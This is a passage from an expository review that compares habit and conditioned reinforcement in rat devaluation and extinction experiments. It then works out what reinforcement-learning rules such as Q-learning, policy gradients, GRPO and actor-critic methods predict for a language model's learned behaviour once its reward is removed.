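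Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sugar session. The rest received it six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the sugar. In a half-hour test without reward the next day, the rats that had received it immediately made the second response less often than the others, but made the first just as often.

This could be evidence for conditioned reinforcement. The first response leads to the sight of the second lever or chain, and if that sight has its own stored value, the illness shouldn't affect that value. The first response would then resemble the tone in second-order conditioning, which kept its effect because it was linked to the food only indirectly.

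The next experiment makes this explanation unlikely. Sixteen new rats had similar training, and all became ill straight after the sugar session. The following day, the experimenters removed the lever and chain and gave half the rats small amounts of sugar water and the other half plain water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first response in the later test but had no further effect on the second, which was already low. If the rats had been making the first response for the sight of the second lever or chain, tasting sugar with both absent shouldn't have reduced it.

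Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first response did depend on the sugar, but that the rats had to taste the sugar after the illness to learn how bad it now was. They suggest that stimuli close to the reward strengthened the second response, and that this effect disappeared as soon as the sugar was associated with illness. If so, these stimuli stopped influencing the rats immediately after devaluation, unlike the cues in the experiments by Parkinson's and Burke's groups.

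### Rats that approach the lever

If a lever slides into the chamber for ten seconds before each delivery of food, many rats start to approach it and touch or bite it, although the food comes whatever they do. Researchers call this *sign-tracking*, and call going to the food cup instead *goal-tracking*. Sign-tracking suggests that the lever has become attractive in itself. Morrison and colleagues found that devaluing the food by pairing it with illness didn't reduce sign-tracking, but other laboratories have reported that devaluation does reduce it.

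In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) asked whether the amount of training could explain the disagreement. They tested 48 rats after five sessions and again after 17 (roughly 125 and 425 pairings of the lever with food). Before each test, the rats had an hour to eat either the training pellets or ordinary chow. After five sessions, the 19 sign-trackers approached the lever as much when full of pellets as when full of chow. After 17, they spent less time at the lever when full of pellets than when full of chow (*p* = 0.035).

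More training had made these rats more sensitive to the food's value, the opposite of what usually happens in the standard account of habits. The 15 goal-trackers were sensitive at both stages, even though they were spending more time at the lever by the second. This agrees with Holland's result after long training with a food signal.

The results were different when the researchers used illness. They gave 38 new rats 17 sessions and then, for some of the rats, paired the pellets with lithium chloride in the home cage. The sign-trackers in this group kept responding to the lever, while the others responded less. Weak aversions can't easily explain the difference, because the sign-trackers had learned to avoid the pellets just as well as the others, both in the test chamber and at home.

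Keefer and colleagues point out that a full rat is already in the state that makes the food less attractive, while a rat with an aversion has to infer from an earlier experience that the food is now bad. Sign-trackers may be able to adjust to fullness but not make that inference. The results still conflict, however, because two other groups found that lever approach did decline after illness. These experiments also measured how rats approach a lever, not whether they work to make it appear, so none shows directly what devaluation does to a conditioned reinforcer.

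### Could the click be keeping the habit going?

Conditioned reinforcement could explain Adams's 1980 result even if his rats had no habit. They might have kept pressing for a repulsive pellet because pressing also produced sights and sounds that had long accompanied food. Since a food cue can still reinforce a new response after the food has lost its value, it could presumably also maintain an old one.

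On this view, though, a cue should gain this power early in training. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value of a feeder click would be above 0.99 after 50 pairings with food. The click should therefore have been almost equally attractive to Adams's rats with 100 rewarded presses and those with 500, but only the rats with 500 kept pressing after devaluation. Bouton's rats with about 1,054 rewarded presses had even more chances to learn the value of any click, but they stayed goal-directed.

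A much slower learning rate, such as 0.01, would help only a little. The click would still be gaining value between 100 and 500 pairings, which could explain some of the difference between the groups. But something else would also have to change with training, such as how much the rats relied on the click compared with how much they wanted the pellet.

The chain experiment is also evidence against this explanation, because the rats made the early response less often after tasting the sugar by itself. But those rats had earned sugar in only one session, so the result may not apply to a rat that has earned the same pellet hundreds of times.

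Conditioned reinforcement may matter more in some procedures than in others. Vandaele and colleagues produced rapid habits with a sliding lever, which researchers also use to produce sign-tracking, so some of the presses may have come from rats that were attracted to the lever itself. Sign-trackers with only a few sessions of training keep responding after illness or fullness has devalued the food, which would look like a habit in a devaluation test. An experimenter could check for this by comparing sign-trackers and goal-trackers on the same task, or by using a response that doesn't require contact with the object that signals food.

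An experimenter could test the role of the click by training rats for a long time, making the pellets repulsive and then running the usual test without food. Pressing would still produce the click for half the rats. If conditioned reinforcement maintains the pressing, these rats should press for longer than the rats that hear nothing. Another group could hear the click many times without food before the test, with the lever absent. This should weaken the click as a reinforcer without weakening the link between the lever and pressing. If that group still pressed as much as the others after devaluation, the click could not be the main reason for the habit.

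### Learning new responses

Even where habits and conditioned reinforcers survive devaluation equally well, they differ in what they can add to an animal's behaviour. A habit of pressing a lever makes a rat more likely to press that lever in that situation, but it doesn't lead the rat to start pulling a chain, because it provides no feedback on whether pulling the chain went well.

A click with value can strengthen any action that produces it. Burke's group used a lever for some rats and a chain for others, and neither had ever earned food. The temporal-difference rule allows this because its error includes the value of the next state, whatever the animal did to get there. A single stimulus could therefore reinforce many responses, including ones the animal had never made when the stimulus last came with food.

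If the click sounds repeatedly without food, its value falls for all those responses, including ones the rat hasn't tried for some time. Habits don't depend on each other in this way, so a rat that gives up pressing one lever could still have a strong habit of pressing another in a different chamber.

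## How long habits last, and what ends them

Experimenters usually test a habit by devaluing the food, but test a conditioned reinforcer by withholding the food. A habit may therefore seem to last longer only because it was tested against a different kind of change. *Habit and persistence* (2024), a selective review of this question, found little evidence that habits are permanent or even unusually persistent.

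### How a habit declines without food

Steinfeld (2019), in *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference*, trained 16 rats to press a lever over 12 sessions, with 30 pellets in each. Eight of the rats then developed an aversion to the pellets. Over the next four days, all 16 could press for 15 minutes a day in a second chamber, where the lever produced nothing.

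By the second and third days, pressing was falling towards zero in both groups, with no reliable difference between rats with and without the aversion.

Steinfeld also trained 32 rats for only three sessions, enough to make pressing goal-directed, and their pressing declined in the same way. He gave them three sessions without food instead of four, and he ran the two experiments separately, so comparing them doesn't establish which kind of pressing fades faster.

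### When a press brings the devalued food

Two days after the last test without food, Steinfeld let the lever deliver pellets again. In the chamber where they had formed the habit, rats with the aversion pressed about as fast as the others in the first minute, with no detectable difference (*p* = 0.85), but far less over the full half hour. The lever delivered a pellet about once every 30 seconds at most, so a rat would have received only one or two in that first minute. Among rats with only three sessions of training, those with the aversion were already pressing less than the others in the first minute.

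The control rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* also pressed the lever less when it delivered the food that had made them ill, although their aversion had made no difference when the lever delivered nothing. The researchers describe this as direct punishment of the habit. Rats that had received eticlopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, pressed as much as rats with no aversion. Learning from this punishment therefore seems to depend partly on dopamine.

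A habit that survives devaluation can break down within a single session once pressing the lever delivers the devalued food. The cached value of pressing may fall with each repulsive pellet, or the taste may return control to the goal-directed system. Other experiments with unexpected food make the second explanation quite plausible.

### Long training can speed up extinction

In the 1960s, several experimenters trained rats to run down a straight alley to a box of food and then left the box empty. Rats with many rewarded runs sometimes stopped running sooner than rats with fewer. Psychologists call this the *overtraining extinction effect*. It appeared mainly when the reward was large and came at the end of every run. One explanation is that an empty box is more frustrating after a long series of large rewards, and another is that the change is easier to notice.

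These experiments show that more training doesn't always make a response more resistant to the loss of its reward. They came before the devaluation test was in regular use, so they don't show whether running was a habit for the rats that gave up quickly.

Certainty of reward matters here because it also encouraged habits in Bouton's experiments with tones. If the food stops, even one tone without food is new to a rat that could always earn it, whereas three in a row are not unusual for a rat that could earn a pellet in only half the tones, since the chance of this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight.

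Older research on extinction found that responses rewarded only some of the time usually outlast those rewarded every time. If this holds for Bouton's procedure, the training that made some rats press out of habit, regardless of the food's value, should also make them stop sooner than the goal-directed rats once the food stops coming.

Most laboratory habits come from interval schedules, on which a rat makes many presses for each pellet. This would also make pressing decline slowly once the pellets stop, whether or not it was a habit. When an overtrained rat presses for a long time without food, the schedule may explain more of the persistence than habit does.

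A recent study of people comes closer to finding that long practice protects a response when reward stops. In *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman Behavioral Sequences (Behavior Chains)*, Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues (2025) taught participants a first response that led to a second, then extinguished the second and tested the first. Participants who had learned more than one such chain made the corresponding first response less often, and extended training did not reduce this effect. Among those who had learned only one chain, extended training made the first response insensitive to the extinction of the second.

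This fits the evidence from rats and children that having a choice keeps behaviour goal-directed. It's less clear that this shows resistance to extinction. The researchers extinguished the second response, which made the first one less useful, much as devaluing a food does.

### Two explanations of a lost sensitivity

An overtrained rat that ignores the devaluation of its food may no longer know that pressing produces that food. Perez and Dickinson assume this in their model, in which habit learning replaces the earlier knowledge. Bouton thinks the rat keeps the knowledge, but the habit inhibits it in the place where the habit formed.

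In the earlier formula, the proportional fall in pressing is (1 − *w*) × *k* × *d*. On the erasure account, the rat's memory of which food the lever gives (*k*) falls to 0. On the suppression account, *k* stays high and the habit's share of control (*w*) rises.

Suppose the memory is perfect (*k* = 1), the food has lost all its value (*d* = 1), and *w* is 0.95. Devaluation then reduces pressing by only 5 percent. If something lowers *w* to 0.3, the same devaluation reduces pressing by 70 percent. But if *k* is 0, devaluation doesn't reduce pressing at any value of *w*. The useful experiments therefore loosen the habit's control without letting the rat relearn what the lever does.

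### An unexpected food

Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020), in *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, trained rats extensively to press for either grain pellets or sugar pellets. In one more session, half the rats received the other kind of pellet for pressing. The experimenters then gave some rats in each group an aversion to the original pellet. The aversion did not affect pressing in rats that had always earned the same food, but it reduced pressing in rats whose food had been switched.

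The switch gave the rats another session where pressing produced food, so they could have relearned something about the lever. However, they would have learned that the lever gave the new pellet, while their aversion was to the old one.

Relearning is a less likely explanation for the results of another experiment in the series. Rats formed a habit of pressing a lever for food, and some developed an aversion to that food. Just before the test, half of all the rats spent 30 minutes in their home cages eating an unrelated kind of pellet. Among these rats, those with the aversion pressed less than those without it. The aversion made no difference among the rest. Eating in the home cage taught the rats nothing about the lever, and fullness can't explain the difference because both groups being compared had eaten beforehand.

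The result also counts against Adams's suggestion that overtrained rats remember only that "something good" follows a press. Illness had made the rats averse to one particular pellet. They could press less for that reason only if they still knew that the lever produced that pellet.

Bouton's group found a similar effect while trying to explain a puzzling result. In a 2018 experiment, rats practised one response extensively in one chamber and, near the end, learned a second response in another chamber in interleaved sessions. The first response should have become a habit but was still sensitive to devaluation. Further experiments showed that it did become a habit if the rats had no sessions in the second chamber, or if those sessions began only after the first response was fully trained. Free pellets in the second chamber during the last part of training, with no second response to learn,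 were enough to make the first response goal-directed again.

Bouton thinks this may be why de Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits in people. Participants might have formed habits that some unnoticed feature of the procedure then switched off. This is possible, but it could explain away almost any such failure unless someone identifies the feature and shows that habits appear without it.

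The finding also matters for experiments that devalue food by feeding animals just before the test, because the meal itself might make a habit goal-directed for a while. This could explain why Vandaele and colleagues found that rats pressed less after eating their fill of grain pellets, even though an aversion to the same pellets had no effect. The explanation holds only if the meal surprised the rats, and animals that have been through several such tests may well expect it.

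### A change of chamber

Moving an overtrained rat to another chamber weakens its habit, but experimenters disagree about whether its behavior also becomes goal-directed. *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits* (Thrailkill and Bouton, 2014) tested rats in the chamber where they had learned to press a lever and in a second, familiar chamber where they had never pressed one. As Steinfeld describes the key experiment, all the rats pressed less in the second chamber. An aversion to the food reduced pressing only in rats with moderate training, by about the same amount in both chambers. The overtrained rats had lost some of their habit in the second chamber but had not become sensitive to the food's value.

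Steinfeld found a bigger change. The aversion clearly reduced pressing in his overtrained rats on their first day in the second chamber, even though they had received as much training as the rats in the earlier study. He acknowledges that the results are inconsistent. One difference is that the earlier rats were tested in both chambers on the same day.

He then asked whether one response could be a habit in one place and goal-directed in another. Rats pressed for three sessions in a first chamber and 12 in a second, and some of them developed an aversion to the pellets in both places. Among the 15 rats he analysed, the aversion reduced pressing in the first chamber (*p* = 0.034) but not significantly in the second (*p* = 0.23).

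In a larger experiment with the same training, Steinfeld analysed 47 rats and added a third chamber where the rats had never pressed. The aversion reduced pressing in the first chamber (*p* = 0.019) and in the third (*p* = 0.014), but again not significantly in the second (*p* = 0.094). Steinfeld concluded that leaving the habit's chamber is enough to restore goal-directed control, even if the rat does not return to where it first learned to press.

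These numbers show that the rats used their knowledge of the food in the first and third chambers, but it's less certain that they failed to use it in the second. In the larger experiment, the difference in the second chamber was about half a standard deviation (the thesis prints 0.05, apparently a misprint for 0.5), compared with slightly more than one in the other two. The effect of the aversion didn't differ significantly between chambers in either experiment. *Stimulus control of habits* objects to any definition of habit that relies on the absence of this kind of difference.

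Habits can survive a change of chamber too. After the 16 overtrained rats had stopped pressing in the second chamber, Steinfeld returned them to the first. They began pressing again, and rats with the aversion pressed about as much as the others (*p* = 0.75). The habit had lasted through both the days without food and the earlier period of goal-directed pressing.

An extinguished habit can return as a goal-directed action. Bouton reports that this happened when his laboratory trained rats to press a lever in one chamber, extinguished pressing in a second and tested them in a third. Fujimaki and colleagues found something similar with *resurgence*, the return of an old response when a newer one stops being rewarded, according to Behaviorist Book Club's *Resurgence of goal‐directed actions and habits*. They trained rats on one lever for a few sessions or many, then taught them to press another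 lever for food. The first response did return, but less strongly if the researchers had devalued its food, even after the longer training. Food from a new lever may be the kind of surprise that made Bouton's rats goal-directed, so it's hard to separate the effect of resurgence from the effect of the food.

### Silencing parts of the brain

A more direct way to weaken a habit is to inactivate a brain region that supports it. In 2003, Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily inactivated the infralimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, in overtrained rats. The rats' pressing became sensitive to devaluation again. Inactivating a region can't restore lost knowledge, so this is strong evidence that the rats still knew what pressing earned them after overtraining.

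The evidence from the dorsolateral striatum is harder to interpret. In a 2004 experiment, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine found that rats with damage to this region stayed goal-directed despite long training. But the damage was done before the rats learned to press, so they may never have formed a habit that could suppress goal-directed control. Two years later, the same researchers temporarily inactivated the region instead and found that rats became more sensitive to changes in the relation between pressing and food. Bouton cites this as another case in which suppressing the habit circuit restores goal-directed control.

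Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018), in *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding by Infralimbic*, recorded from the infralimbic cortex while training mice on schedules that favoured either habits or goal-directed actions. Activity there reflected the outcomes of goal-directed actions but not those of habits. When the researchers used light to inhibit the region just as a mouse made a habitual response, the mouse became sensitive again to changes in what the response produced. The information about outcomes must therefore have survived somewhere else in the brain.

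The infralimbic cortex probably does more than store habits. In the 2018 rat experiment with interleaved sessions, inactivating it reduced an extensively practised response that was still goal-directed, but not a newer one. Bouton concludes that the region matters when a behaviour has had a lot of practice, whether or not it has become a habit.

The infralimbic cortex also plays a part in extinction. In *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status*, rats learned to fear a chamber where they received shocks, then spent two sessions there without shock. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex interfered with their use of what they had learned in the sessions without shock. The dissertation proposes that the region helps an animal switch between two conflicting things it has learned. For an overtrained rat, these would be the habit of pressing and the knowledge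 that pressing gives a particular pellet; for a frightened rat, they would be that the chamber is dangerous and that it is now safe.

### How extinguished responses and signals return

Bouton based his suppression account on this similarity to extinction. Rats that have stopped pressing because it no longer brings food often start again in another chamber, after a delay, or when they receive free food. A signal that has stopped producing a reaction can regain its effect in similar ways. In the standard example, a rat freezes at a tone paired with shock, stops freezing when the tone comes without shock in a second chamber, and freezes again when it hears the tone back in the first.

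Free food can make a rat start pressing again without being a sign that pressing works again. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that learned two actions for two different foods, then stopped performing both because neither produced food anymore. When the experimenters gave them one of the foods for free, the rats resumed the action that used to earn it, so they had remembered throughout extinction which action went with which food.

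Extinction seems to teach an animal to withhold a particular response in a particular place. In experiments by Travis Todd and colleagues that Steinfeld reviews, rats learned two responses under several signals. Extinguishing one response in a chamber made it less likely to return there, even under a different signal, while the other response returned more readily. If the rats had learned only that the chamber no longer provided food, both responses should have been equally unlikely to return.

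The table compares the return of extinguished learning with what happens to a habit. In Bouton's account, the habit corresponds to extinction, because each is the second thing the animal learns and suppresses the first.

| Change | After extinction | After a habit has formed |
|---|---|---|
| A different chamber | The old response or reaction returns | Goal-directed control often returns |
| Unexpected food | The old response returns | Goal-directed control returns |
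| The passing of time | The old response or reaction returns | No clear evidence that goal-directed control returns |

The last row is a gap in the comparison. If habits behave like extinction, a long break should make an overtrained rat more goal-directed. Steinfeld's larger experiment gives a slight hint of the reverse. Rats that had been sensitive to the aversion in the first chamber showed no difference in the first minute there two days later, when pressing again earned pellets. He suggests that the habit may have recovered. One minute of pressing is weak evidence, and testing rats after weeks away from the lever would be more informative.

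It is harder to tell whether conditioned reinforcers recover after they fade, because most research on recovery measures reactions to a signal, not work done to obtain it. In *Differential Effects of Dorsal and Ventral Medial Prefrontal Cortex Inactivation during Natural*, rats that had almost stopped poking their noses into a hole for sugar resumed when each poke produced a tone, still without any sugar. This shows that a cue can revive a response, but it may not show that a faded cue has recovered, because the tone would not have faded if it wasn't played during extinction.

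### Suppression or erasure

The best evidence for suppression comes from rats that became sensitive to devaluation without a chance to relearn what the lever did. This happened when they ate an unrelated food in the home cage and when experimenters silenced the infralimbic cortex. Tests in other chambers provide weaker evidence. Perez and Dickinson's model would need to change to explain these results, because if overtraining had erased the rats' knowledge of what the lever did, they could not have regained it without relearning.

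Garrett and colleagues would question whether these rats had a habit at all. In their account, overtrained animals still plan ahead but attribute the illness to a separate situation, and a change of surroundings could alter which situation they think they are in. To plan this way, the animals must still know which food the lever produces. If Garrett's group is right, no habit was suppressing that knowledge, but the case that it was never erased is just as strong.

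None of these results shows that overtraining erases knowledge of the outcome. An overtrained rat that keeps pressing for a devalued food in its usual chamber may have lost that knowledge, or may have kept it without using it. Much longer training might still cause some loss, since the habits in Steinfeld's experiments came from 360 rewarded presses, and Bouton concludes only that the older knowledge stays at least partly intact. Most of the behavioural evidence also comes from Bouton's laboratory.

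Evidence on extinction suggests that, with both habits and signals, an animal responds less when food stops but keeps much of what it learned. The speed of decline is therefore a poor measure of how long the learning lasts. In *Effects of the amount of acquisition and contextual generalization on the renewal*, the amount of earlier training strongly affected how much an extinguished response came back in another chamber. Two responses could thus fall to zero at the same rate and still differ in how readily they return.

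## What learning algorithms keep when reward is removed

Researchers have to infer a rat's learning rule from its behaviour, but programmers write the rule for an artificial neural network, so anyone can work out on paper what should happen to a learned behaviour when its reward stops. Some rules make the behaviour fade along with a stored value, much as a click loses its appeal when reward no longer follows it. Others leave the behaviour unchanged unless something else alters the network.

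### How reward changes a network

A neural network is a long series of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called *weights*. Given a situation, the network calculates a score, or *logit*, for each action it could take. In a language model the actions are *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that make up its text. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With only two actions, A and B, the probability of A depends on the difference between their logits, *L*:

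*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.41 gives 0.6, and a difference of 4.6 gives 0.99.

In reinforcement learning, the network takes an action, and a program or another model scores the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score usually isn't part of the network's input. Nothing in this process corresponds to a rat eating a pellet, and the reward leaves no trace except the change in the weights.

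This is close to Thorndike's law of effect, but a network may also represent what its actions lead to, because doing so could have helped it earn reward. A language model also learns much about consequences from text before reward training begins.

### Matching the animal procedures

The comparison between habits and conditioned reinforcers was flawed because it compared the effects of devaluation with those of omission. The same mistake is easy to make with networks, so the table matches each change in a network's circumstances to the closest animal procedure.

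| Change after the network has learned A | Closest animal procedure | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues, but no action earns reward | Extinction | Depends on the algorithm |
| Training continues, and only B earns reward | Reversal, like the swapped sounds in Burke's experiment | They shift towards B |
| Training continues, and reward arrives at random | Contingency degradation | They change, with no consistent direction on average |
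| Training is over, and a user states a new goal | Devaluation, tested without food | Nothing |

In the last row no learning algorithm is running, so learning can't make the behaviour fade. The network keeps the stored values or learned policy it already uses to choose actions. Its behaviour changes only if it uses the stated goal when it works out what to do, as a goal-directed rat uses the current value of the pellets.

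The comparison with devaluation is inexact in other ways. Illness changes what the rat itself wants, whereas a new instruction tells the model what somebody else wants. A rat also starts learning from its first unrewarded press, while a network with fixed weights doesn't change them however often it repeats an action. A language model might still change course within one conversation, because it takes the earlier text as input and that text may show that an action has failed.

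A closer copy of the rat experiment would train the network further on examples in which the outcome is bad and the action that used to produce it is absent. It would then test, with the weights fixed, whether the network still takes that action.

### Choosing by estimated value

Q-learning, the standard example of value-based learning, stores a value for each action in each situation and updates it using the temporal-difference error. At a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value of a lever press shrinks by a tenth on each unrewarded trial.

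How quickly the behaviour fades depends on how the network turns estimates into choices. If the network always takes the action with the highest estimate and B's estimate is 0.2, it goes on choosing A for 16 unrewarded trials before switching to B. An observer could take those 16 trials for a habit. With softmax choice, the preference for A weakens from the start.

After 100 rewarded trials the estimate for A is already above 0.999, and another 10,000 can't push it past 1. Both networks would therefore lose the preference at the same speed, so this kind of value-based learning gives no reason to expect overtraining to protect a behaviour once the reward is gone.

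Longer sequences take longer to unlearn because the loss of a reward at the end has to spread back through the value estimates for earlier steps. Carvalho and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of stored values, since one local change in the environment can make many of them wrong.

### Learning the policy directly

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of actions without choosing by a stored value for each one. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, derive the average effect of one update on a logit:

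expected change in an action's logit = learning rate × probability of the action × (its reward − average reward)

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the equivalent formula for a task with many situations. This formula has an extra factor for how often the network reaches each situation. Reward therefore does not correct a preference for an action in a situation that no longer comes up in training, however badly that action would now do.

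With two actions, the average reward is *p* × (reward for A) + (1 − *p*) × (reward for B). Subtracting this from the reward for A leaves (1 − *p*) times the difference between the two rewards. A's logit therefore changes by the learning rate times *p*(1 − *p*) times that difference, and B's logit changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Together these give

expected change in *L* = 2 × learning rate × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (reward for A − reward for B)

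If both actions now earn nothing, the difference between their rewards is zero, so the expected change is also zero and the network keeps choosing A as often as before. The same would happen if both earned 1, because the rule responds only to whether one action earns more than the other. In value-based learning, the estimated value of A falls whenever A earns less than it used to, regardless of what B earns.

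Now suppose that choosing B gives a reward of 1 and choosing A gives none. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 for a network that chooses A 60 percent of the time, but only 0.0099 for one that chooses A 99 percent of the time. Unlearning therefore starts about 24 times more slowly in the second network, which rarely tries B and so has little opportunity to learn that B is rewarded.

With a learning rate of 0.1, lowering the probability of A to 0.5 takes about 8 average updates from 0.6, about 540 from 0.99, and more than 5,000 from 0.999. Raising the probability from 0.5 to each of those levels took the same number of updates when A was the only rewarded action. In this simple case, then, overtraining a network makes its behaviour harder to reverse.

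Garg and colleagues simulated a severe case in which a network had three actions and only one was rewarded. The network started with logits of 10 for a worthless action and 0 for the others, so it chose the worthless action with a probability of about 0.9999. The standard method learned nothing useful in 1,000 trials, and had less than one chance in 20 of ever trying the rewarded action in that time. A version that used the exact average update also failed, even though it didn't depend on which actions came up, so luck wasn't the whole problem.

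A similar limit holds when the possible results are more varied. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model that can succeed, give a fallback answer or make an error. It proves that when one of these results has probability *p*, the policy gradient is at most a constant times (1 − *p*). The gradient shrinks as the model settles on any of the three, even error.

These derivations assume plain gradient steps, but most language models are trained with optimizers that rescale each step using the size of recent gradients. This rescaling could narrow the 24-fold gap. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested related formulas for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens. It found that the formulas correlated only weakly with what happened in training, and suggests that the optimizer is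 the reason.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found much better agreement. Its approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of models, with a median error of 12.7 percent in the size of the change. So such formulas can describe real training, although neither work measured how fast a model loses a particular behaviour.

### Learning from groups of answers

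Many developers now train language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model produces several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and an automatic checker may give each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely.

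If no answer earns reward, every answer's reward equals the group average. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-driven part of the update is then exactly zero, as it is whenever all answers in the group receive the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't matter how many wrong answers there were. Removing all reward from a behaviour therefore doesn't weaken it through this part of the update, even after eight failures in a row, which would discourage a rat.

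If B now earns reward and A does not, the group has to contain both before the model can learn. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that a group of size *G* provides no signal:

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

About 2 percent of groups of eight answers contain only A when *p* is 0.6, and about 92 percent do when *p* is 0.99.

Dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for this. In a group with seven As and one B, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the update. In an evenly split group, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the update only doubles. By Bay and Yearick's formula for the average update, the 24-fold gap between *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.99 shrinks to about 17-fold with groups of eight. With very large groups, the gap would be about 5-fold, since a large group almost always contains a few Bs.

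*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, does not divide by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, because doing so gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The developers also discard groups whose rewards are identical and sample more prompts until the batch is full. This keeps the batch useful, but the model still learns nothing about B from a prompt that produces only A.

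The algorithm can also try the same prompt again. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes a procedure that draws up to four extra groups of eight answers and drops the prompt for that step if none of them is mixed. At *p* = 0.99, the chance that all 40 answers are A is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. Redrawing therefore raises the chance of learning from the prompt from about 8 percent to 33 percent, but it requires generating many more answers.

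Groups in which every answer earns the same reward also limit what overtraining can do. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that once a model solves a problem almost every time, nearly all its groups contain only correct answers and learning on that problem stalls. Adams's rats made 400 extra presses that all earned food, but in GRPO, 400 extra correct answers in groups with no mistakes would have no direct effect on the weights.

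Bay and Yearick calculated that groups of eight answers would give no learning signal 44 percent of the time, using a published set of 215,608 maths problems with one language model's success rate on each. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trains on about 7,500 problems for roughly 20 passes, with eight answers to each problem per pass, or about 160 answers per problem overall. If the model masters a problem early, most of those answers would add little. Training on other problems could still strengthen a heuristic that they share with the mastered one.

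Random reward behaves differently from no reward because it produces groups with mixed rewards. On average it should favour neither action, but *clipping*, a common safeguard, may introduce a bias. Clipping stops the algorithm from pushing up a token's probability once it reaches a limit, often 1.2 times its old value. A token at 0.5 could then rise to 0.6, while one at 0.01 could reach only 0.012.

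Some researchers think clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do, so training with random rewards could strengthen an old heuristic. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews this idea and the conflicting results on random rewards, and treats the role of clipping as an open question.

### A fading critic beside a lasting policy

In the most widely used actor-critic system for language models, the policy writes answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the critic's prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the critic is often a "value head", an extra output attached to a network, while *SALT* (2026) says it is often an additional model about as large as the policy.

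Suppose A has always earned a reward of 1 and B has earned nothing, and the policy chooses A with probability 0.99. Then all reward stops. The table compares this system with a value-based learner that started with the same preference. The value-based learner and the critic both have a learning rate of 0.1.

| Unrewarded choices of A | Value-based learner: probability of A | Critic's estimate of reward | Actor-critic policy: probability of A |
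|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 22 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The critic's negative errors do not change the policy on average. While the critic still predicts reward, each choice of A produces a negative error and lowers the logit of A slightly. Each choice of B produces the same error and lowers the logit of B by 99 times as much, but B is chosen one ninety-ninth as often, so the two effects cancel.

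Even if the policy chose A on every trial, the probability of A would fall only to about 0.9898 before the critic's estimate reached zero, assuming the policy also has a learning rate of 0.1. The probability would then stop changing because there would be no error left. If it started around 0.6 instead, it could drift further by chance in either direction on individual runs.

The critic's estimate fades when reward is removed, as a conditioned reinforcer does under extinction. While it lasts, it can also strengthen a new action that leads to a situation the critic rates highly, just as the click strengthened pulling a chain. The policy behaves like a habit that stores no value. One network can contain both a critic and a policy, and an experimenter who measured only the critic would conclude that the learning had disappeared.

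GRPO has no critic, so a model trained with it has no built-in counterpart to the click. The model may have learned some internal estimate of how well an answer is going, but GRPO doesn't use that estimate to assign credit. Anything that persists after training has to be in the policy.

### What makes an unrewarded behaviour decay

After reward is removed, the policy stays the same only if nothing else influences the weights. Developers sometimes add other influences, and the two-action case shows how strong each would be.

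**Entropy bonuses.** An entropy bonus pays the network for spreading its probability more evenly. Working through the same derivation, a bonus with coefficient *c* has the effect of an extra reward for B equal to

*c* × *L*

When the probability *p* of choosing A is 0.99, an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01, chosen for illustration, has the same effect as an extra reward of about 0.046 for the other action. The bonus would eventually make both actions equally likely, but the factor *p*(1 − *p*) slows this change just as it slows learning from reward. In simulated control tasks where Garg and colleagues swapped two actions halfway through training, a bonus of this kind didn't seem to help the standard method.

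Some recent training runs use no such bonus, including those in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026).

**Penalties for leaving a reference model.** Developers can also penalise the network for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the version from which the training started. The measure of distance is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two actions, a penalty with coefficient *β* has the effect of an extra reward for B equal to

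*β* × (*L* − *L* of the reference model)

*Where Groups Split* and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* both use a penalty coefficient of 0.001. If the reference model had no preference between A and B, the penalty would favour B by only about 0.005 at *p* = 0.99. The penalty's direction matters more than its size, because if the reference model already chose A 99 percent of the time, the penalty would resist any move away from A. Developers who retrain a model to remove a behaviour, with that same model as the reference, therefore also slightly reward it for keeping the behaviour.

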